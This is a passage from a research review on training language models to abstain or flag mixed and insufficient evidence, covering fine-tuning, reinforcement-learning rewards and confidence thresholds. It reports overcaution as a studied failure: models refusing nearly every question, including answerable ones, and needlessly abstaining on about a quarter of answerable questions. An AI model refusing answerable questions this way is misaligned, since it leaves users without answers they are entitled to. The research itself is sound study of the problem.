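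*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice for posts on the social network X. The system adds up the quality of the evidence on each side and picks the stronger side. If the evidence is insufficient or the sides tie, it answers "refuted". This fits the task, which has no ambiguous label and is to decide whether a post deserves support. CoVer's accuracy was 86.0 percent, but about 81 percent of the posts were labeled "refuted", so always giving that answer would have done nearly as well. With both labels weighted equally, CoVer scored 64.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for always answering "refuted".

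Requiring evidence against a claim before answering "refuted" doesn't help if the model mistakes irrelevant text for evidence. In one of the systems that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, two roles propose quotations for or against a claim, and a third, the auditor, judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. A program then answers "refuted" only if the auditor has accepted a quotation against the claim and none for it. When the real evidence was removed, leaving only passages about other claims, this system still judged 38 of 300 claims to be supported or refuted, compared with 43 for a single prompt to the same model.

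One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage from an unrelated fact-check mentioned a prank website called React 365, and the auditor accepted the passage as proof that the claim came from a prank site. The 27-billion-parameter model rejected the quotation when used as auditor, and the number of claims given a direction fell to 25. Most of the directions given without the real evidence matched AVeriTeC's labels, so the models may also have drawn on memory or on passages that happened to be relevant.

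## Supervised training on ambiguous and insufficient-evidence labels

Prompts that define the ambiguous labels help, but some models still pick a side when the evidence conflicts or treat irrelevant text as evidence. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on many examples where the right answer is not to pick a side. Researchers have chosen these examples using the model's own mistakes, expert judgement or the votes of many annotators, or created them by deleting evidence from answerable questions. The method they use determines what the model learns to label "ambiguous".

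### Labels from a model's own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They added "I am sure" to the training example if the answers matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. Both kinds of example included the correct answer, so fine-tuning taught the model both the answer and whether to trust its own knowledge of it. In a variant that sorts the questions without reference answers, they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers "unsure".

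They then tried R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions, including questions about invented concepts. Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters refused 87 to 99 percent of the questions after R-Tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, they refused only 1 to 35 percent, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. However, these sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that always said "unsure" would have scored 100 percent.

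R-Tuning's labels depend on whether the model answers correctly, not on whether the evidence is clear. If a record contains Card and Krueger's result and the model gets the direction wrong, R-Tuning would label the example "unsure", although the evidence in the record is clear. If the model correctly answers "mixed" for the study by Azar and colleagues, the label would be "sure". A different model would therefore need different labels for the same questions.

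### Deleting the evidence

Labels for insufficient evidence have to depend on what the record contains. In the 2026 paper *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, for example, the label "UNANSWERABLE" means that the passage doesn't supply the answer, whether or not the model could produce it from memory.

An easy way to produce such examples is to take an answerable question and remove a fact the answer depends on. One question in MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, is when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where Peter Jackson filmed *The Lord of the Rings*. The answer comes from three passages, which give the filming location (New Zealand), the people who first brought enslaved Africans to New York (the Dutch), and the date on which the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman became the first European to sight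 New Zealand.

| Passages in the record | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Filming location, the Dutch in New York, Tasman's voyage | 13 December 1642 |
| Filming location, the Dutch in New York, a passage that doesn't help | Insufficient evidence |

Without the passage on Tasman, a reader can still identify the people and the country but not the date. The question is the same in both records, so a model can't get both right from the question's wording alone.

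The unhelpful passage keeps the number of passages the same, so a model can't infer the answer from the record's length. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), whose experiments include this question, fill the gaps in incomplete records this way in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes tests for such unintended clues. In a dataset whose records range from 1 to 120 passages, the number of passages alone scored 0.563 at separating sufficient from insufficient records, where 1 is perfect, so record length was a weak clue.

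Another method keeps the passage and changes the question, but this can also give away the label. When the new question was unrelated to the passage, counting the words they shared separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The same count scored only 0.573 on unanswerable questions that people had written about the passage.

A model may still be able to answer a question after a fact is removed from the evidence. If the passage on the filming location is missing, the record no longer identifies the country, but many models can name it anyway. On MuSiQue questions with two of the three passages supplied, Li, Shung and Stadie found that success was high only when those two included the last fact in the chain. The people who write the labels have to decide whether common knowledge may fill a gap, and the prompt has to include the same rule.

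Deletion could also teach the difference between conflicting and missing evidence. The study by Azar and colleagues would give four versions of one record:

| Employment findings left in the record | Right label |
|---|---|
| Losses in competitive markets and gains in the most concentrated ones | Mixed |
| Only the losses | Decreases |
| Only the gains | Increases |
| None | Insufficient evidence |

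A model trained on many such sets would have to examine the evidence on each side before choosing a label, because recognising that minimum wages are a disputed topic wouldn't be enough. Removing all results published after a given year would similarly produce sets that reflect the evidence available at different dates.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, do include conflicting evidence, but they train their model to give the reference answer whenever the record supports it, even if other text in the record contradicts it, and to abstain when the support is missing. This lowered the rate of unsupported answers by more than 60 percentage points compared with training that focused on conflicts, and accuracy on supported questions stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on answers alone left the rate near 100 percent. Sticking to the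 reference answer makes sense when the contradicting text is false, but the same training would teach directional overcommitment when both sides are sound.

### Learning when the evidence becomes sufficient

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) extend the matched pair to a chain of four records for each question. C0 contains only weakly related text, C1 has part of the evidence, C2 has just enough evidence, and C3 adds further support or harmless extra text. The model should abstain on C0 and C1 and answer on C2 and C3. They applied this method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, to a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using 2,400 questions (9,600 records).

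Ordinary fine-tuning would treat the four records as separate examples. Sato and colleagues add penalties that depend on where in the chain the model starts to answer. For each record i, they calculate a score

$$s_i = \log P(\text{answer}) - \log P(\text{abstain})$$

which is positive if the model prefers answering. The penalty for the step from C1 to C2 is

$$\max(0,\; s_1 + m) + \max(0,\; m - s_2)$$

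where m is a required margin. Take m = 1 as an example. A model with a score of 0.5 on C1 and 3 on C2 gets a penalty of 1.5, all of it for being too ready to answer from partial evidence. The penalty disappears once the score is at most −1 on C1 and at least 1 on C2. Other terms penalise a large drop in the score from C2 to C3 and a drift towards abstaining on ordinary questions.

They compared this with three other ways of training the same model. One used only the sufficient records. Another, based on an earlier method called SEAL, taught the model a special rejection token and used that token's probability while generating the answer. The last was modelled on R-Tuning, but its "sure" and "unsure" labels came from the evidence in the record instead of the model's own errors. All figures in the table are percentages.

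| Training | Abstains on C0 and C1 | Answers on C2 | Starts answering at C2 | Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 93.4 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 9.5 |
| Sufficient records only | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| Rejection token | 92.5 | 93.0 | 78.1 | 10.1 |
| Sure or unsure | 90.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 16.3 |

Including insufficient records in training produced by far the largest gain. The boundary penalties beat the rejection token by only 2.6 points on starting to answer at the right record and 0.6 points on unsupported answers. Sato and colleagues trained one small model once per method and used automatic judging, so differences this small could be due to chance. The rejection token also did better when harmless text was added to a record. The model trained with it still favored answering in 90.4 percent of cases, compared with 71.9 percent for boundary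 training.

The drawback appears on ordinary answerable questions. The F1 score for answer quality is different from the one for labels, and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Training | Exact answers (%) | Word-overlap F1 | Needless abstention (%) | Unsupported answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 45.9 | 0.584 | 23.4 | 8.3 |
| Sufficient records only | 54.6 | 0.660 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
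| Rejection token | 47.9 | 0.590 | 23.6 | 8.1 |
| Sure or unsure | 43.8 | 0.544 | 24.7 | 11.5 |

All three methods that taught abstention made the model abstain on about a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Some of these abstentions may be harmless, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. But exact answers still fell by 7 to 11 percentage points compared with the model that always answered.

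The weakest results came when a record mentioned the right people or places but lacked a fact linking them. Sato and colleagues found this problem in unanswerable questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where boundary training still produced unsupported answers 18.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than the rejection token (16.7 percent). The rates on the other two datasets were 5.6 and 4.2 percent. An economics record can have the same gap if it reports that a wage law raises menu prices and that restaurants with fewer customers cut jobs, but not whether higher prices drive customers away. All the facts are relevant and seem to point to job losses, but in the algebra of signs the middle link is "?", so the effect along the whole path is also "?".

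This training included no conflicting evidence, because Sato and colleagues rejected any chain in which the extra text in C3 changed the answer. Their model therefore learned to abstain when evidence was missing, and how it would behave on a record with two sound but opposed findings is unknown.

### Refusing to act on a flawed analysis

Multi-fact questions have short answers that are easy to check. The task in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) is closer to judging research. The model must recognise when evidence doesn't support a causal claim. Most prompts present an analysis with a statistical flaw and tell the model to act on it, without asking whether the claim holds. The correct response is to treat the claim as unsupported. The flaws include confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and effect, and survivorship, where the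 data leave out cases that failed or dropped out.

Yin compared four models, or "arms", each with 14 billion parameters. The percentages of correct refusals are based on 40 rated outputs per model, and the ranges show where two sets of ratings differed.

| Model | Correct refusals when told to act | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate | False refusals of sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 without further training | 25 | 75–85 | 8.9 |
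| R1-Distill, trained for general reasoning | 10 | 60–75 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 trained on correct pairs | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 trained on scrambled pairs | 5 | 7.5 | 91.1 |

Before training, Qwen usually noticed the flaw when asked to evaluate the claim. Training seems mainly to have taught it to use this ability without being asked. Xu found a similar gap in fact-checking, where models that overlooked a conflict in their verdict often recognised it when asked directly.

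The model trained on correct pairs refused only 3 of 281 sound claims, so it didn't reach 100 percent by refusing everything. Its refusals also named the specific flaw in each analysis. But it almost never checked a number or did a calculation, so it may have learned to recognise what a flawed argument typically looks like.

For the scrambled control, Yin shuffled the same answers, pairing claims with answers written for other claims. This model's training data contained just as many careful refusals, yet the model was almost never right about flawed claims and rejected nearly all the sound ones. Evidently, the training examples have to show which claims deserve caution, not just contain cautious language.

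Training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 1,063 examples followed by 60 steps of reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model gave 40 correct refusals out of 40, so reinforcement learning could not improve that score. The scrambled control also suggests that the supervised examples taught the model to refuse correctly. Shuffling the reinforcement data didn't change which kind of response each claim called for, so that stage still rewarded the right kind, but it didn't repair the damage from supervised training. A harder test could still show a benefit from reinforcement learning.

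The model's performance on new kinds of claim is uncertain. The 40 outputs are repeated answers to eight task templates, and the training examples came from the same eight families. Yin didn't document a check for overlap between the training and test prompts. Only five of the 281 sound claims were explicitly held out from training. The model accepted all five, but a model that wrongly refused 45 percent of new sound claims would still do so about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

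Two sessions with AI models rated the refusals blind to which model had written them, and their ratings matched on all 160 outputs from the four arms. But Yin didn't record which models did the rating, and if they were the same or similar, they could make the same mistakes. No human expert checked the ratings. The false-refusal rate is less reliable still, because it comes from an automatic judge. On flawed claims, an automatic judge had counted 56.2 percent of the scrambled model's responses as correct, while the rating sessions counted 5 percent. When the sessions rechecked 18 of the successful model's responses to sound claims, one found no false refusals and the other found one.

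### One label, several labels or a number

Sato and Yin trained models that can withhold an answer, and both studies measured whether the models did so at the right time. Neither measured whether a model could tell conflicting evidence from missing evidence, because the only problems in the training and test records were gaps and flaws. Adding conflicting records with the same abstention label might teach a model to withhold more reliably, but a reader still couldn't tell from the label whether the evidence was conflicting or missing.

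Another option is to train a model to give every label that fits. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Linguistics students gave each pair every label that fit some reading of it, and the researchers reviewed their work. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but the pair is neutral if each is married to someone else.

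AmbiEnt was too small for training, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned older, smaller models on other datasets and tested them on AmbiEnt. The best model gave exactly the right set of labels for 43.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing among the seven possible sets. Crowdworkers who saw candidate readings reached 89.7 percent by majority vote.

A set of labels can show that a sentence pair has more than one reading, but having several readings is different from having mixed evidence. When nine crowdworkers each had to pick a single label for the ambiguous pairs, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.12. It rose to 0.67 after the sentences were reworded to allow only one reading. Rewording would not resolve mixed evidence, such as a job loss in one market and a job gain in another.

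A model can also learn how often people choose each label. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write out a percentage for every label. They used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, but the target still came from human labels. The reward is

$$H \times (1 - D)$$

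where D is the distance between the model's percentages and the votes, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and H measures how evenly the votes are split.

| Training | Average distance from the votes | Accuracy on the most popular label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3 |
| Most popular label only | 0.477 | 69.9 |
| Vote shares, without H | 0.192 | 73.6 |
| Vote shares, with H | 0.181 | 76.8 |

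Training on the most popular label improved accuracy but moved the model further from the votes, since it taught the model to ignore disagreement. Training on vote shares improved accuracy and moved the model closer to the votes. H is meant to give disputed pairs more influence, but the algorithm compares several answers to the same pair and divides the differences in reward by their spread, so H nearly cancels out because it is the same for all of those answers. The extra gain in the last row may therefore have another cause.

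Votes also reflect how people read, including their mistakes. In one pair, the first sentence says that economists grew tired of clever analyses and turned towards data collection, and the second says that they grew tired of both. Of the votes, 45 percent were for "implies", 17 percent for "neutral" and 38 percent for "contradicts", though the first sentence hardly implies the second. The untrained model gave "contradicts" 100 percent. After training, it gave "implies" 20 percent, "neutral" 50 percent and "contradicts" 30 percent. This halved its distance from the votes, from 0.64 to 0.32, but its top label was now "neutral", which had the fewest votes.

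In this task, "neutral" is the closest label to insufficient evidence, so votes for it can show that information is missing. Votes are less informative about conflict, because an even split between "implies" and "contradicts" could mean that the evidence points both ways, that the sentence has two readings or that half the voters misread it. A "mixed" option would let annotators say which they meant.

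The third kind of output is a confidence score that changes with the evidence. For their method, SuffiCE, Li, Shung and Stadie gave a model different parts of the evidence for a question, had it answer ten times from each part, and counted the correct answers. They then trained a copy of the model to choose between "answer now" and "seek more information", using the share of correct answers as the target probability for "answer now". Three correct answers out of ten gave a target of 30 percent.

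The table shows the results, in percent, for the question about New Zealand and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

| | Without the passage on Tasman | With all three passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 | 30 |
| Confidence before training | 98 | 96 |
| Confidence after training | 16 | 34 |

Before training, the missing date made no real difference to the model's confidence. Li, Shung and Stadie show that the average squared error of such scores has two parts. With two records for one question, it equals

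$$(\bar{c} - \bar{p})^2 + \frac{(\Delta c - \Delta p)^2}{4}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the average confidence and average success rate, and Δc and Δp are their changes from the incomplete record to the complete one. After training, the error is (0.25 − 0.15)² + (0.18 − 0.30)²/4 = 0.014, down from 0.698. A model that always gave 15 percent for this question would have no error in the first part, but it would miss the change entirely.

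Across four models and three datasets, two on medical diagnosis and one drawn from MuSiQue, SuffiCE lowered the average squared error by 20 to 60 percent compared with the untrained score. Rescaling the untrained score achieved part of this reduction, but SuffiCE's error was still 5 to 28 percent lower than the rescaled score's. Training the 9-billion-parameter model only on complete records, without incomplete ones, raised its error on MuSiQue from 0.078 to 0.101, even with the same number of training steps.

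The score predicts whether a particular model will answer correctly, which is slightly different from whether the evidence is sufficient. The question about New Zealand is answerable with all three passages, but the model answered it correctly only 30 percent of the time, so a low score was appropriate. None of the records in these experiments contained conflicting evidence, and the score alone couldn't identify a conflict. The score would have to accompany a label, as in "mixed, 90 percent".

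Scores have one practical advantage over training a model to abstain, because users can choose their own threshold afterwards. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three sets of factual questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After R-Tuning, an average of 29.0 percent of the answers the models gave were wrong. Without R-Tuning, the same models had an error rate of 23.6 percent when a program withheld the answers that varied most in meaning across repeated attempts and was set to answer the same share of questions. The rate fell to 20.9 percent when the models were first trained only to answer correctly and a small classifier then estimated confidence from their activations. The models answered from memory, so the comparison covers only gaps in their own knowledge.

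## Reinforcement learning that rewards withholding an answer

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs, so a developer can set how heavily to penalize a false direction compared with a needless abstention. But the model learns only from the outputs it happens to produce during training, and a reward for withholding an answer can lead it to stop answering altogether.

### One training step with eight answers

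Suppose a model has to answer from memory what happened to fast-food employment in New Jersey, relative to Pennsylvania, after the 1992 minimum-wage increase. In group-based training, the model answers the same question several times, eight in this example. It answers twice that employment rose, as Card and Krueger found, four times that it fell, and twice "I don't know".

A scorer then gives each answer a reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use three levels: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The eight rewards add up to −2, so the group average is −0.25. The training program turns each reward *r* into an advantage,

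$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group average and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are (0.83 here). A right answer gets an advantage of (1 + 0.25)/0.83 = 1.51, an abstention 0.30 and a wrong answer −0.90.

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one step can change the model, and a KL penalty discourages it from drifting away from the original model. The program then moves on to other questions, and the model writes new answers each time.

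The same calculation gives these advantages for other groups of eight:

| The eight answers | Average reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.25 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.25 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.75 | | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 7 abstentions | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | |
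| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | −0.125 | | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | | 0 | |

Training encourages abstention whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones. Wei and colleagues class every group that contains both a right answer and an abstention as discouraging abstention, but the New Jersey example is an exception. If all eight answers are abstentions, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question, even if it could have answered correctly.

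Many developers use only two reward levels, 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, all eight responses get the same reward, so training does not favor abstaining. If any answer in the group is right, training discourages abstentions as strongly as errors.

### What the three-level reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows the average results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B when it was given retrieved text.

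| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised, reference answers only | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, two levels | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by 29 percentage points and right answers by 8, compared with the two-level reward. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time.

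Questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, resemble directional questions because they invite a guess. Wrong answers on these questions fell from 39.8 to 16.5 percent. Abstentions rose only from 10.7 to 14.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 and concluded that 0 is best. This conclusion depends on their score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which gives no credit for abstaining. On CRAG, the model trained with +0.5 scored 34.7 and abstained on 33.7 percent of questions, while the one trained with 0 scored 37.2 and abstained on 24.0 percent. If each abstention earned half a point, the +0.5 model would score 51.6 and the other 49.2.

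### How training can end in permanent abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026), prove that a reward of this kind can train a model to abstain on every question, including those it can answer. In their analysis, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82 percent for λ = 4.5.

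The result holds under three conditions. First, answering every question has to lose points on average. Second, the model has to use a shared signal of limited range to decide whether to answer each question, so that pushing it towards abstaining on one question affects the others. Third, the model itself has to do the abstaining during training.

Suppose that λ is 4.5 and that a model would get 90 percent of the easy questions right and 20 percent of the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions. But if the two kinds are equally common and depend on mostly the same parameters, training on the hard questions discourages answering much more than training on the easy ones encourages it, and the model answers both kinds less often. With λ =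 1 the values are 0.8 and −0.6, so answering every question earns points on average and the first condition fails.

The anchor should prevent such a drift, but it weakens just when the model needs it. Let *a* be the probability of answering a question, *m* the average score for answering it, and *v* the internal score that determines *a*. Taking one question by itself, training changes *v* in proportion to

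$$a(1 - a)\,\left[m - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value of *v* and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. It multiplies the reward's push and the anchor's pull alike, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no correction from either.

Che and colleagues prove that the average loss per question then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time. A developer watching the average reward would see it rise steadily towards zero and could easily take this for progress.

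Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of a larger penalty when answers are rare. One wrong answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the larger penalty makes the standard deviation 4.5 times as large. Training then works as if the penalty were 1, and favours answering above 50 percent confidence instead of above 82 percent.

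To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 percent of them right. In a control that ignored the rewards on hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so those rewards made the model stop answering the easy ones. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't be the cause.

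A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, far longer than most developers would wait.

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL and TIAR avoided this. Both methods use a penalty of 1, which the division leaves unchanged, and answering may have gained points on average in their training data. TruthRL's results with retrieved text fit the second reason, since Llama initially got 48.8 percent of CRAG questions right and 43.5 percent wrong.

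The results without retrieved text fit less well. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 30.6 percent of the test questions correctly and 48.1 percent incorrectly, so answering lost points on average, at least on those questions. After TruthRL, it still answered about a third of them, mostly correctly. Training may have ended before the model stopped answering entirely, or a free-text "I don't know" may behave differently from a forced choice at the first token, the only form Che and colleagues tested.

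One of the TruthRL runs does look like a collapse. When Wei and colleagues scored answers by string matching instead of with a language model, the trained model abstained on 96.4 percent of CRAG questions and got none right. String matching can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, so answering may have earned less reward on average than abstaining. A scorer that is too strict about the wording of "mixed" could have the same effect.

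### Setting the reward question by question

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a case even more sensitive to the refusal reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search Wikipedia before answering, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing. When trained from scratch with a refusal reward of only 0.05, the model refused 99.9 percent of the test questions. With no refusal reward, it learned to answer 49.3 percent correctly, so refusing was a poor strategy in the long run. But refusing is much easier than searching, and it may have earned more reward early in training.

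Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own refusal reward. A version of the model that never refuses first attempts the question, which gives an estimated success rate *p*. The refusal reward is

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. For a question with a success rate of 30 percent, refusing earns 0.70 if γ is 1 and 0.21 if γ is 0.2. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so the model should refuse in the first case and answer in the second. At γ = 0.2, refusing pays only if the success rate is below about 25 percent.

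AWA-RL also compares the share of refusals in each batch of questions with the share expected from the success rates, and lowers the reward for refusing if the model refuses too often. For instance, when the expected share is 20 percent and the actual share is 60 percent, a refusal reward of 0.21 drops to −0.39. A refusal then earns less than a wrong answer, so the correction for over-abstention temporarily rewards guessing over refusing.

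The table compares models that had first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model. All figures are percentages.

| Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 66.4 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

At similar refusal rates, AWA-RL beats the fixed reward by only about 2 percentage points. Its main advantage is in training from scratch, where it ended with a refusal rate of 24.6 percent at γ = 0.2, compared with nearly 100 percent for the fixed reward.

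Adding unanswerable questions to the training data without rewarding refusals had much less predictable results. When these questions made up 30 percent of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2 percent of the test questions, while the model that had started from worked examples refused 1.8 percent.

### Adding hard questions that have an answer

A model can also learn to abstain too often if its training lacks difficult examples in which answering is right. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one model as both a searcher that collects passages and a generator that answers from them. If the passages are sufficient, the generator earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If they are insufficient, it earns 1 for abstaining. The reward for abstaining therefore depends on whether the passages are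 sufficient, whereas TruthRL's depends only on what the model says.

Abstaining on poor evidence is easier than finding the right answer in good evidence, so the generator can learn to reject any evidence that contains irrelevant material. To counter this, Park and colleagues added irrelevant passages to records that still contained the answer. Without these passages, the generator abstained more often on sufficient evidence, and its average accuracy on seven question sets fell by 2.6 points from 47.2 percent. Because the tests didn't allow abstention, this drop shows that abstaining too much during training had also made the model worse at answering.

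A simplified model shows why the harder examples help. In this model, the generator answers only when the difficulty of the evidence is at or below a threshold. If no sufficient record is harder than *b*, and a threshold above *b* would make the generator answer on more insufficient records, then the best threshold is at most *b*. Training then doesn't reward the generator for answering from harder evidence, even where it could. Park and colleagues prove that with enough sufficient records above *b*, some of which the generator can answer correctly, the best threshold is always higher than *b*.

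### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the model's stated confidence, and the model always answers. Each training question needs two passages, and the training data left out none, one or both of them, depending on the question. Calibration error was 0.03 after this training and 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 percent with the confidence term and 63.0 percent without it.

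Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other question sets, the error was 0.21 with the calibration reward and 0.46 without it. That is a large improvement, but the stated confidence is still far from reliable.

The reward needs its correctness part because a model could otherwise get a perfect calibration score by giving answers that are certainly wrong with zero confidence. For a calibrated model with probability *p* of being right, the full reward averages

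$$p - p(1 - p) = p^2$$

which is highest for the best answer. It is nearly flat close to zero, though: raising *p* from 0 to 10 percent gains only 0.01. Counting correctness twice makes the same improvement worth 0.11. The choice of calibration score matters too. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared gap, a calibrated answer with a 50 percent chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence.

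Che and colleagues propose this kind of reward, with extra weight on correctness, to fix collapse. The model has to answer every question during training, so abstaining cannot take over. A program applies the threshold only when people use the model. On the same mix of questions, the share answered at the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent in the smaller model and reached 98 percent in the larger one. However, a small classifier estimated the confidence from the models' activations, so it is unclear whether the models could have stated it in words.

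Like SuffiCE's score, a confidence score trained this way predicts whether the answer is right. If the model knows the answer from memory, the reward favours high confidence even when both passages are missing. On a test of whether the evidence provided supports an answer, the correct response would be "insufficient evidence".

### Should the model abstain, or should a program do it?

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge if it always answers. But this is a problem only if nobody sets a confidence threshold below which answers are withheld. The practical question is whether training a model to abstain leads to better decisions about when to answer than applying such a threshold.

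Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL, as they had R-Tuning, with a threshold based on how much repeated answers varied in meaning. Both methods answered the same share of questions. The original models would have got 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL's models declined to answer wrong, compared with 84.6 percent of those the threshold ruled out. TruthRL's models made fewer errors overall because they gave better answers, not because they were better at deciding when to abstain.

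Their method combines accuracy training, here with the two-level reward, and a threshold on confidence read from the activations. Its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3 8B, for which the error rate was 5.1 points lower. For the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average.

Changing the reward for abstaining is a poor substitute for moving a threshold. Raising that reward from −0.5 to +0.5 in TruthRL changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, although it changed by 18 in Wei and colleagues' own test with retrieved text. Part of the reason may be that TruthRL divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group contains abstentions and only one kind of answer, right or wrong, the advantages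 are the same for any abstention reward between the rewards for wrong and right answers. The exact reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

A trained model could be just as adjustable if it followed a threshold stated in the prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3 14B to do this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and an abstention earns 0. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale.

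They compared four training arms and ran each three times. Arms A and B showed each question with a single threshold, while C and D showed it with 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in turn. Arm A compared answers in groups of four, and the other arms used groups of eight. In D, the reward always used 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The table gives results on 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were absent from training.

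| System | Average score | Answered (%) | Wrong among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 |
| A: groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| B: groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0 | 25.7 |
| C: groups of eight, three thresholds | +0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| D: as C, but reward fixed at 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
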